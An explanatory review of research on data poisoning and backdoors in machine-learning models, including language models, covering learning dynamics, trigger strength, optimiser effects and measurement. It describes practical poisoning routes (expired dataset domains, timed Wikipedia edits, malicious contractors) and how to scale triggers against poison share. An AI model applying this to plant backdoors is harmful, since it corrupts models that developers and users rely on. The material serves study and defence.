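# How Optimisation Speed and Training Dynamics Affect Susceptibility to Data Poisoning

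## What is data poisoning, and what does training speed mean?

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit the examples, so anyone who can change the examples has some influence over the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted software that generates signatures of computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

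The damage from a given set of poisoned examples depends partly on how the victim trains the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attack performance varied substantially between training protocols. Training speed, which is one part of a protocol, can mean either how quickly training fits the data as a whole or how quickly the model fits the poison compared with its real task.

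### Who can poison the data

Large models train on text and images that programs collect from the public web, in quantities too large to check by hand. Most research on poisoning assumes that an attacker can get examples into such a collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to do this.

One attack uses expired domain names. Many image datasets are distributed as a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture under the old caption. For 60 US dollars, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 pictures. For 1,000 dollars, they could have controlled between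 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined.

Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots that model developers use for training. Editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would rarely appear in a snapshot. But the snapshot program processes articles in a documented order. An attacker can predict the minute when it will reach a given page and make the edit just before then. The later correction does not change the snapshot.

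Developers also train on data that people write for them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that outside contractors often supply the examples used to refine a language model, and that an attacker could be among them. They add that how practical such an attack would be is less well studied.

There are few documented attacks on working systems. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on three systems that kept learning from new data after their release. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours in 2016. Attackers also sent mass mailings to mislead Gmail's spam filter and submitted doctored ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Attempts to poison the training data of large language models are now public as well. In January 2026, Landymore reported in *Engineers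 Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* on a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to AI companies' crawlers. It is unknown whether any of this code survives the companies' filtering.

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) applies this scheme to the whole field. Knowledge can cover the clean data, the model and the training settings. In the worst case the attacker knows all of these, but more often the attacker designs the poison against a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the victim's. Capability depends on who runs the training. If the victim runs it, the attacker controls only some of the examples. If the victim outsources it to a dishonest contractor, the attacker also chooses the training settings. Training speed can therefore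 be a defence only when the victim runs the training.

### What the attacker wants

Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, for instance by marking stop signs as speed-limit signs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, label flipping may require poisoning a large share of the training data.

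Targeted poisoning aims to make a model give wrong answers on one or a few chosen inputs without reducing its general accuracy. For example, an attacker might want a malware detector to classify one particular malicious file as safe.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that Vassilev and colleagues call the first backdoor attack, the attacker pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. Cinà and colleagues also describe triggers that are patterns blended into the whole image, or natural objects such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. In text, the trigger can be a rare phrase.

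*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses a coarser division, grouping backdoors and other targeted behaviours as "integrity attacks" and separating them from attacks on availability. Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct and the attacker changes only the inputs, often too slightly for a person to see. These attacks usually need more poisoned examples, but they work even when someone else assigns the labels.

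Most experiments on training speed concern backdoors, because a backdoor gives the model two distinct things to learn.

### How training works

Training a model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Training reduces the loss by moving the parameters in small steps against the gradient.

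The training program does this for a small group of examples at a time, called a batch. One update of the parameters is a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With θ for the parameters, n for the number of examples in the batch and g₁ to gₙ for their gradients, the rule is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Each example, whether clean or poisoned, contributes its own gradient, scaled by η/n.

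For example, a toy spam filter might have two parameters, w and v. It adds w to a message's score if the message contains the word "lottery", and v if it contains a rare phrase that an attacker has chosen as a trigger. The higher the score, the more likely the filter considers the message to be legitimate. Both parameters start at zero, so the filter initially gives every message a 0.5 probability of being legitimate. The attacker plants one lottery spam message that contains the phrase and is labelled "legitimate". Its gradient is −0.5 for both parameters, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 32, it raises w and v by 0.1 × 0.5 / 32, or about 0.0016 each.

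Suppose the same batch holds ten ordinary lottery spams with correct labels. Each lowers w by the same 0.0016, so w falls overall. None contains the phrase, so their gradient for v is zero and they don't cancel the poisoned message's increase to v. As w falls over later steps, the filter's error on the poisoned message grows, which increases that message's gradient and makes v rise faster. Eventually the filter catches lottery spam unless it contains the phrase. In a real network, most parameters serve many purposes, so these effects are less cleanly separated, but the example shows how a few poisoned messages can matter among many clean ones, because the clean ones have almost no effect on what the model learns about the trigger.

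The learning rate often follows a schedule, typically falling towards the end of training. The optimiser is the rule for turning gradients into steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the formula above unchanged, with a randomly drawn batch at each step. Each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, so parameters with small gradients move slowly. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This evens out the steps, so a parameter with small but steady gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients.

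Language models go through at least two stages of training. In pretraining, the model starts from random parameters and learns to predict text from a huge collection. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a much smaller set, such as questions with good answers. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for one epoch with batches of 32 and a constant learning rate of 0.00005. With 10,000 examples, this takes 313 steps.

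### Two kinds of speed

Optimisation speed is how quickly training lowers the loss on the whole training set. It depends on the learning rate, optimiser, batch size and number of steps, all of which whoever trains the model can choose. Poison learning speed is how quickly the model fits the poisoned examples compared with the clean ones. A researcher who knows which examples are poisoned can measure it by recording each group's loss during training (its loss trajectory) and comparing the two curves.

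Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, describe training on poisoned data as two tasks at once, a clean one and a backdoor one, with the loss split between them. The same split shows why one speed can change without the other. Let q be the poisoned share of the data, C the average gradient on the clean examples and P the average gradient on the poisoned ones. Under SGD an average step moves the parameters by −η × G, where

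G = (1 − q) × C + q × P

For a small step, the resulting changes in the two losses are approximately

change in clean loss = −η × (C · G)

change in poison loss = −η × (P · G)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The learning rate multiplies both lines, so it drops out of their ratio. Doubling it makes both losses fall twice as fast and leaves their order as it was. If the model fits the poison by step 200 and the clean data by step 1,000, then at double the rate it gets there at about steps 100 and 500. Training has sped up, but the poison still arrives five times sooner than the task.

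The learning rate can still decide whether an attack works. If these two runs both stop at step 150, the slower one ends before the model has fitted the poison and the faster one ends after. So when an experiment finds more backdoors at higher learning rates, the reason may be only that training got further, not that the model learned the poison faster relative to the clean data.

The attacker can affect the ratio without changing any training setting. Adding poisoned examples raises q, which gives P more weight in every step, and making the trigger more conspicuous changes P itself.

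The argument holds only for steps so short that the gradients barely change along the way. A large step can overshoot, and may do so more for one group of examples than for the other. Switching from SGD to Adam changes the direction of the steps as well as their length, which can change both speeds at once. If the learning rate falls during training, a poisoned example that appears late moves the parameters less. Experiments are needed to measure how much these effects matter in a real network.

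### How to tell whether an attack worked

Backdoor studies report clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

For example, an attacker might want a classifier for ten kinds of animal to label every picture containing a yellow square "frog". The test set has 1,000 pictures, 100 of each kind. The poisoned model labels 940 of the unaltered pictures correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the square to the 900 pictures that do not show frogs, leaving out the frog pictures because "frog" is already their correct label. The model labels 855 of the 900 altered pictures "frog", so the attack success rate is 95%. A model trained on clean data might have a clean accuracy of 94.5% and label 9 of the 900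 altered pictures "frog", which is 1%.

Judging a backdoor attack takes both clean accuracy and attack success rate. An owner would easily put a half-point drop in clean accuracy down to chance, and *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) gives this as the reason victims do not easily notice a backdoor. A model that labels everything a frog would have an attack success rate of 100%, and only its clean accuracy of 10% would show that it is useless. Availability poisoning has no trigger to test, so its success is measured by the drop in clean accuracy. That drop also makes such attacks easier to spot with routine monitoring.

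These definitions need some adapting for language models. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Attack success rate was the share of triggered outputs that switched to German, and clean accuracy was the share of untriggered outputs that did not switch. Clean accuracy does not measure the quality of the English, so they also ran standard language benchmarks. They tested phrases that resembled the trigger as well, to check that only the exact trigger activated the backdoor.

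Researchers can see when the backdoor appears by taking both measurements during training as well as at the end. The evidence conflicts on whether models learn the poison before or after the clean data. Li and colleagues found that image classifiers fitted the poison well before the clean data, yet they cite an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on the clean examples early in training. The order matters for defence. If the model learns the poison first, early stopping (ending training before the model has fully fitted its data) keeps the backdoor and leaves the real task partly unlearned, but a defender may be able to identify the poisoned examples by how soon their loss drops. If the model learns the poison last, early stopping can keep the backdoor out, but a filter that discards whatever the model learned fastest would remove clean data and leave the poison in place.

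## Which does a model learn first, the poison or the task?

Whether a model learns the poison or the task first depends mainly on how common the trigger is and how strong it is compared with the features that identify the real classes. A linear model with two parameters shows why, and its predictions fit most of the measurements on image classifiers. Language models often learn the trigger after the task, which needs further explanation.

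### A model with two parameters

Suppose a classifier has to sort examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Every example has a task feature s, which equals +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The attacker picks some positive examples, adds a trigger of size a to each and changes their labels to −1. These poisoned examples make up a fraction p of the training set (the q of the previous section). The trigger feature t equals a in the poisoned examples and zero in all the others. The model computes

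output = w × s + v × t

and predicts the class that matches the output's sign. Both parameters start at zero. The loss on an example is half the square of the difference between output and label, which makes the algebra simpler than a logarithmic loss would.

Let u = v × a, the amount that the trigger adds to the output. An ordinary positive example then gets the output w, and a triggered one gets w + u. If each batch is the whole training set, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η gives

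change in w = η × (1 − p) × (1 − w) − η × p × (1 + w + u)

change in u = −η × p × a² × (1 + w + u)

The trigger's size counts twice in the second line because a larger trigger increases both the gradient for v and the amount each unit of v adds to the output.

When p is small, w covers a fraction η of its remaining distance to 1 each step. Its time constant, the number of steps to cover about 63% of the distance, is therefore about 1/η. The trigger's contribution u covers a fraction η × p × a² of its remaining distance each step, so its time constant is about 1/(η × p × a²). Training ends with w = 1 and u = −2, because the trigger has to cancel the task feature and then pull the output down to −1.

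With a learning rate of 0.1, 1% poison and a trigger of size 3, the task's time constant is 10 steps and the trigger's is 1/(0.1 × 0.01 × 9), or about 111 steps. The backdoor takes over when the output on a triggered positive example falls below zero, which happens at step 82. This is sooner than 111 steps because u only has to reach about −1, half its final value.

| Step | Output on an ordinary positive example (w) | Trigger's contribution (u) | Output on a triggered positive example (w + u) |
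|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | −0.66 | 0.32 |
| 82 | 0.99 | −0.99 | just below 0 |
| 300 | 1.00 | −1.86 | −0.86 |

At step 50, the model has almost finished learning the task, but the backdoor does not work yet. The loss on the poisoned examples starts at 0.5 and climbs to about 1.3 near step 19, because learning the task makes the model more confident that these examples are positive. The loss is still above 0.5 at step 50 and returns to that level only when the backdoor starts to work.

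With a trigger of size 10 and the same 1% of poison, p × a² equals 1 and both time constants are 10 steps. The model then gets triggered examples wrong from the first step. A larger trigger would make the model learn the poison faster than the task. The two speeds are equal whenever p × a² = 1, so an attacker who plants one-hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as large for the model to learn the poison at the same speed.

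Halving the learning rate to 0.05 doubles both time constants, to 20 steps for the task and about 222 for the poison, and the backdoor takes over at step 164 instead of 82. The model still takes about eleven times as long to learn the poison as the task, because the learning rate cancels out of the ratio.

A trigger that the model learns quickly is not always the most useful one for the attacker. Because u ends at −2, v ends at −2/a, which is closer to zero for a stronger trigger. Suppose the attacker trains with a trigger of size 10 but can show only one of size 3 to the finished model, perhaps because it has to fit on a sticker. That trigger adds 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 to the output, which is too little to change the prediction. If the attacker had trained with size 3, the same trigger would have added −2. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved a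 version of this effect for linear classifiers on noisy data. They also found that in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with 5% poison and a fixed trigger at test time, attack success rose with the strength of the training trigger up to a point and then fell.

### How clean examples help the poison

As in the earlier spam filter, the clean data help the trigger to grow. If the training set contained only poisoned examples, the task feature and the trigger would always appear together, and the data would not show which one explained the label. With a trigger of size 3, training would end at w = −0.1 and u = −0.9. The model would then give negative outputs to positive examples even without the trigger, which is a general error rather than a backdoor. Clean examples push w up to 1, so the trigger alone has to account for the flipped labels.

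*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports that, in both language models and an image classifier, some small sets of poisoned examples failed to produce a backdoor when they were the only fine-tuning data, but reliably produced one when mixed with clean examples that had the same task and format. The researchers' explanation, which they also illustrate with a toy model, is that clean examples resolve the ambiguity in the poisoned ones. A model that learns the task first may therefore be better prepared to learn the trigger.

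### What the linear model leaves out

The task in the worked example is unusually easy because one strong feature is enough to classify every example. Real image classes depend on many weaker features, such as textures and outlines, that vary from picture to picture. In the linear model, a task feature of size 0.3 would have a time constant of 1/(0.1 × 0.09), or about 111 steps, the same as a trigger of size 3 in 1% of the examples. The order depends on how p × a² compares with the squared size of the task's features, so a model can learn even a rare trigger before a hard task.

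The linear model also takes its features as given, whereas a deep network learns them. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines how this affects a fully trained model by comparing a linear classifier with one that also has a single quadratic feature, which can respond to the square of some combination of the inputs. The data were noisy in the trigger's direction, so a weak or rare trigger might never produce a working backdoor, however long training lasted. In the linear classifier, the backdoor's success depended on p × a², the same quantity that sets the speed in the worked example. With the quadratic feature, it depended on p × a⁴, because the feature's response to the trigger is proportional to a² and the weight on the feature is proportional to p × a².

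With the quadratic feature, a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong compensates for a hundredfold cut in poison, while the linear classifier needs one ten times as strong. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack success rate was 97% with the quadratic feature and 15% without it. Seddik and Seddik aligned the feature with the trigger by hand, but when they trained it by gradient descent, its alignment still reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. Their results don't directly measure speed, but they suggest that a linear model underestimates what a rare trigger can do in a network that learns its own features.

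Adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a larger effect on which is learned first. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, studied a toy problem with nearly the same algebra. With learning rate η, the error remaining after k steps on a part of the data with frequency f is (1 − η × f) to the power k, so gradient descent learns rare parts slowly. Raising the learning rate does not fix this, because the common parts become unstable first. The paper compares gradient descent with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same fixed amount. Under sign descent, the update does not depend on frequency.

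One of their experiments resembles a backdoor. They took a dataset of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of its ten classes and added about 10,000 classes with five images each. The added images were copies of the original ones with a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. Each barcode stood for its own class, so this was harder to learn than a backdoor with one trigger and one target.

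In the worked example, sign descent would move w and v equally far at each step. A trigger of size 3 would then gain influence three times as fast as the task, whereas under gradient descent it gained influence eleven times more slowly. When batches are small, Adam favours the trigger less than sign descent does. With 1% poison, only about 28% of batches of 32 contain any poisoned examples, so Adam's running averages would move v roughly half as far per step as w, and the trigger would still gain influence faster than the task.

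However, Adam does not always favour the trigger. The speed at which a model learns a trigger scales with the square of the trigger's strength under gradient descent, but only with the strength itself under sign descent, so a strong and very common signal should gain more from plain SGD. Two experiments with misleading signals in ordinary training data fit this prediction. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a small network learned to classify digits in images that each had a coloured patch matching the digit's class. When the researchers swapped the colours at test time, accuracy was 86% after training with Adam and 66.6% after SGD, so the SGD network had relied more on the patch. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which examines a newer optimiser called Muon, a single misleading pixel appeared in 90% or 95% of the images. When the pixel was faint, SGD resisted it better than the other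 optimisers did, but as the pixel became brighter, it hurt SGD more than Adam or Muon.

### What happens in image classifiers

In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report the broadest measurements of learning order. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded the loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. They used three attacks. BadNets adds a small patch, while the other two change the whole picture: Blended mixes in a faint second image, and SIG adds a wave pattern.

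In most cases, the loss on the poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones. It fell even faster when the researchers added more poison or made the trigger stronger, and p × a² predicts the direction of both effects. Li and colleagues had already seen the loss on poisoned examples fall faster when they raised the share of BadNets poison from 1% to 5% and 10%.

Doubling the amount of poison can change whether a model learns the poison or the task first. Wu and colleagues ran a clean-label attack and used Li and colleagues' method to find the 500 training examples with the lowest loss early in training. All 500 were clean at 5% poison and poisoned at 10%. In the linear model, doubling p only doubles the speed at which the poison is learned, but that is enough to put the poison ahead if the two speeds were already close.

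To explain the fast learning, Wu and colleagues measured how consistent gradients are across examples. Their gradient signal-to-noise ratio for one parameter is the square of the average gradient over a set of examples, divided by the variance of those gradients. Suppose four poisoned examples have gradients of 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The average is 1 and the variance is 0.005, so the ratio is 200. Four clean examples with gradients of 1, −1, 1 and −0.6 have an average of 0.1, a variance of 0.83 and a ratio of about 0.01. The individual gradients are similar in size in both groups, but the clean ones mostly cancel out, so they move the parameter only a tenth as far.

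The researchers averaged this ratio over all the network's parameters under the Blended attack. It was much higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones at every poisoning level and trigger strength, especially in the early epochs. They think this is because the poisoned examples all push the model towards one target class, while the clean examples push it towards ten. This probably explains only part of the gap, since the gradients of clean examples from a single class would also agree more than those from a mixture of classes. The shared trigger also makes the poisoned gradients agree. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) emphasises that the trigger produces nearly the same gradient in every poisoned example, so these gradients add up across a batch, while those from varied clean features partly cancel.

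Poisoned examples also had larger gradients. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned images come from many classes and look very different from each other, so the network has to change a lot to map them all to the same place. But the poisoned examples' effect on training also depends on their share of the data. When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, their gradients were still large and agreed well, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

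The same limit appears in how often the network forgot examples. Wu and colleagues counted a forgetting event whenever the network classified a training example according to its given label in one epoch but not in the next. The network forgot poisoned examples less often as their number and the trigger's strength increased, but it forgot them less often than clean examples only when both were high enough. A high signal-to-noise ratio is therefore not sufficient for fast or stable learning, because the ratio favoured the poison in every condition, including those where the network forgot poisoned examples at least as often as clean ones.

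BadNets was the exception in these experiments, because its poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss. The finished network still had a high attack success rate. The researchers attribute the slower learning to data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping or flipping them. A small patch may not survive these changes, whereas a pattern that covers the whole image usually will. In terms of the linear model, augmentation lowers the trigger's effective strength or the share of examples in which it appears. The network can still learn the trigger later in training because the clean examples do not counteract it.

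Li and colleagues' results support this explanation. They trained without augmentation and found that the model learned the poison first in all nine of their attacks, including BadNets. But they also used a different network, so the comparison can't show that augmentation caused the difference. The earlier study they cite for the opposite order tested only simple BadNets attacks, so its result looks more like another case of a weak trigger than a contradiction.

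### Why language models often learn the trigger later

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) found the opposite order in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, where they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify text. On film reviews with a few meaningless words as triggers, clean accuracy rose before the attack success rate. They argue that this happens because the model learns patterns shared by most of the data before rare ones.

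They tested the idea without poison by training a model on a mix of 6,920 film reviews, to be labelled positive or negative, and 464 news items, to be sorted by topic. After one epoch the model scored 93.7% on reviews, close to the 95.0% it reached after ten. On news it scored 83.9%, nine points below its later result. The model learned the rarer task later, even though the news items had no trigger and no false labels. Sorting news may also be harder, and a run with the proportions reversed would help to separate the effects of rarity and difficulty.

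Rarity does not explain why images and text differ, though. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of their images, and the networks learned the poison first. Zhu and colleagues also tried 10% poison, while sharply limiting how much fine-tuning could change the model. After ten epochs, the word triggers had an attack success rate of only 12%, not far above the model's 7.5% error rate on ordinary reviews.

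The strength of the trigger accounts for more of the difference. At the same 10% poisoning rate, a trigger that rewrote the grammar of the whole sentence had a success rate of 42%. Doubling the poison to 20% raised that to 66%, while increasing the word-trigger poison from 2.5% to 12.5% raised its success rate only from 10% to 14%. These figures show how much of the backdoor had formed by the end of training and do not directly measure how fast it formed, but the effects of both frequency and strength are in the direction that the linear model predicts. The word trigger resembles a small patch in a photograph, and the grammar trigger resembles a pattern blended into the whole image.

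Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast with images. They fine-tuned a network pretrained to recognise objects in a large photograph collection. At a low learning rate, the network learned CIFAR-10 before it learned a patch trigger, but early stopping did not stop it from learning a blended trigger. They suggest that their patch result differs from Li and colleagues' because of the pretraining and the low learning rate.

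Pretraining is the more convincing of these two explanations. A pretrained network already has features that separate cats from lorries, or praise from complaint, so it starts with strong features for the task, while the trigger is new to it. In the linear model, this is like replacing task features of size 0.3 with a single feature of size 1. The low learning rate may only have made the order of learning visible. Zhu and colleagues tested the image network once per epoch, and at a higher rate it could have learned both the task and the trigger before the first test.

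The usual choice of optimiser is also evidence against rarity as the main cause of any delay in learning word triggers. Developers generally train language models with Adam, and a rare signal should lag much less under Adam than under plain gradient descent. If models still learn word triggers late, the likelier reasons are that a single word is a weak signal and that the model has already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining.

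## How is the speed of learning poison measured?

Measuring loss trajectories, as in the previous section, requires a training run for each attack and choice of settings, and the results depend on the learning rate. Researchers have developed two other kinds of measure. One estimates how much a clean model would change if the poisoned examples were given a small weight in training. It works for simple classifiers but poorly for deep networks. The other uses only clean training to predict which test inputs an attacker could most easily cause a model to misclassify. It separated the hardest targets from the easiest on one image dataset but failed on a more complex one.

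### The backdoor learning curve

*Backdoor Learning Curves* replaces training time with a weight, β, on the poisoned examples. Let D(w) be the loss on the clean training examples for parameters w, and P(w) the loss on the poisoned ones. R(w) is a regularisation penalty, usually the squared size of the parameters, and λ sets its strength. For each β from 0 to 1, training finds the parameters w*(β) that minimise

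D(w) + β × P(w) + λ × R(w)

The weight β sets how much a poisoned example counts in training, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a clean example). The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against β, with the attacker's label treated as correct. If the loss drops at a small β, the model learns the backdoor even when poisoned examples have little weight.

In this definition, "speed" means how much the loss falls per unit of weight on the poison, not per training step. Most of the classifiers in the study have a convex loss, so training reaches the same minimum at any workable learning rate, and optimisation speed has no effect on their curves.

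The backdoor learning slope is the slope of this curve at β = 0. Its formula follows from the optimality condition, which is that the gradient is zero at the minimum:

∇D(w*) + β × ∇P(w*) + λ × ∇R(w*) = 0

If β increases slightly, w* has to move so that the sum stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to β gives

H × (dw*/dβ) + ∇P(w*) = 0, so dw*/dβ = −H⁻¹ × ∇P(w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective, which describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the push from the poison into movement. The parameters move a long way in directions where the objective is nearly flat, and only a little where it curves sharply. If T(w) is the loss on triggered test inputs, the chain rule then gives

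slope = dT/dβ = −∇T · (H⁻¹ × ∇P)

The slope can be calculated with influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how the loss on one test input would change if one training example counted slightly more. The slope is the sum of these values over every pair of a poisoned training example and a triggered test input. A developer can therefore compare many settings without retraining on poisoned data for each one, which *Backdoor Learning Curves* suggests as a way to speed up the search for robust settings.

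The raw slope is negative when the model learns the backdoor, and it can be any size. The researchers therefore rescale it:

θ = −(2/π) × arctan(slope)

The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the triggered loss falls steeply, and a value near 0 means it hardly changes.

The two-parameter classifier from the previous section shows how this relates to speed in training steps. Suppose again that 1% of the examples are poisoned (p = 0.01) and the trigger has size a = 3, and add a penalty of λ/2 × (w² + v²). If each group's loss counts in proportion to its share of the data, the slope is approximately −(1 + w)² × p × a² / λ. The number of steps needed to learn the trigger also depends on p × a², so in this model a small p × a² makes both the slope shallow and the learning slow.

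| λ | Slope at β = 0 | θ | Output on an ordinary positive example at β = 1 | Output on a triggered positive example at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −35.7 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | −3.3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | just below 0 |
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

At λ = 1, the penalty roughly halves w. The model still classifies every ordinary example correctly, because only the sign of the output matters. But the trigger's contribution shrinks to about 6% of its unregularised value, and the backdoor fails. The trigger's contribution shrinks more than w because the penalty on both parameters is the same, but a larger v reduces the loss on only 1% of the examples.

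### Results for simple classifiers

The researchers measured these curves for logistic regression, ridge classifiers, linear support vector machines (SVMs) and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. They trained each classifier on 1,500 images to tell two classes apart. The main pairs were handwritten 7s and 1s from MNIST, aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and tench (a fish) and trucks from Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. For the photographs, the classifiers used features from AlexNet, an older pretrained network, instead of raw pixels.

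The triggers were a 3 × 3 pixel patch on MNIST, an 8 × 8 pixel patch on CIFAR-10 and a faint pattern across the whole image on Imagenette. The researchers also tested patches twice as wide and a more visible pattern. Weaker regularisation, more poison and larger or more visible triggers all made the curve steeper. In the more flexible classifiers, the loss on clean test images hardly changed, even when 20% of the data was poisoned. The RBF kernel also has a setting, γ, which controls how sharply the boundary can bend, and lowering it made the curve flatter.

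They then fixed the poison at 10% and compared the slope with the final accuracy under many settings. Models with a very small slope generally resisted the backdoor. For a range of settings, the backdoor failed while clean accuracy stayed high, as in the λ = 1 row above. For the RBF SVM, the best settings combined strong regularisation with a small γ. Stronger triggers narrowed the range of settings that worked, so a model tuned to resist a faint trigger may still be vulnerable to a more visible one.

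In the linear classifiers, the parameters grew as β increased. This helps to explain the protection, because regularisation penalises large parameters. An RBF SVM with weak regularisation and a large γ was already flexible enough to learn the backdoor without such growth. The researchers also used influence functions to find the seven training images that most affected the prediction on a randomly chosen test image. Many of these contained the trigger when regularisation was weak, but not when it was strong.

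### Results for deep networks

The formula for the slope is much less reliable in deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates are accurate for convex losses but often poor in deep networks, partly because the loss can curve too sharply for the approximation to hold. The Hessian is also hard to invert, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) explains that the matrix may even be singular, meaning it has no inverse. Researchers often add a damping term to make it invertible. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that the Hessian was usually singular or close to it even in its controlled experiments.

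Related methods have also had trouble with backdoors in language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on models fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of them poisoned. Gradient-based methods did poorly at tracing the backdoor to the poisoned examples, which closely resembled the clean ones. A method that also used the models' internal representations found almost all of the poisoned examples.

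For deep networks, *Backdoor Learning Curves* therefore estimates the slope by training twice, once with β = 0 and once with a small weight h:

slope ≈ (T at β = h − T at β = 0) / h

The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on all ten Imagenette classes. They trained for more epochs instead of weakening the regularisation, since longer training lets a network fit its data more closely. *Backdoor Learning Curves* gives estimates for four values of h, and those for the smallest and largest appear here.

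| Network | Poison | Epochs | θ at h = 0.01 | θ at h = 1 | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9026 | 42% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 0.9169 | 72% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 0.9281 | 53% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9377 | 81% | 99% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9189 | 88% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 0.9231 | 94% | 98% |
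| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 0.9384 | 89% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9403 | 95% | 99% |

The researchers take the values near 1 as a sign that the networks are highly vulnerable. But the measure barely distinguishes attacks that mostly fail from attacks that almost always work. In the first two rows, θ at h = 0.01 is 0.9955 and 0.9965, while the attack success rates are 42% and 72%.

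The arctangent is partly responsible because it squeezes all steep slopes towards 1. Those two values correspond to raw slopes of about −141 and −182. Undoing the rescaling does not solve the problem, because ResNet-18 has the same θ of 0.9955 after 10 epochs with 5% and with 15% poison, while the attack success rate rises from 42% to 88%.

With h = 1, θ responds more clearly to the amount of poison, but it still ranks some attacks incorrectly. ResNet-18 has a higher θ after 50 epochs with 5% poison than after 10 epochs with 15%, although the first attack succeeds much less often. This version also has no practical advantage, because it requires training on the poison at full weight, and a developer who has done that can measure the attack success rate directly.

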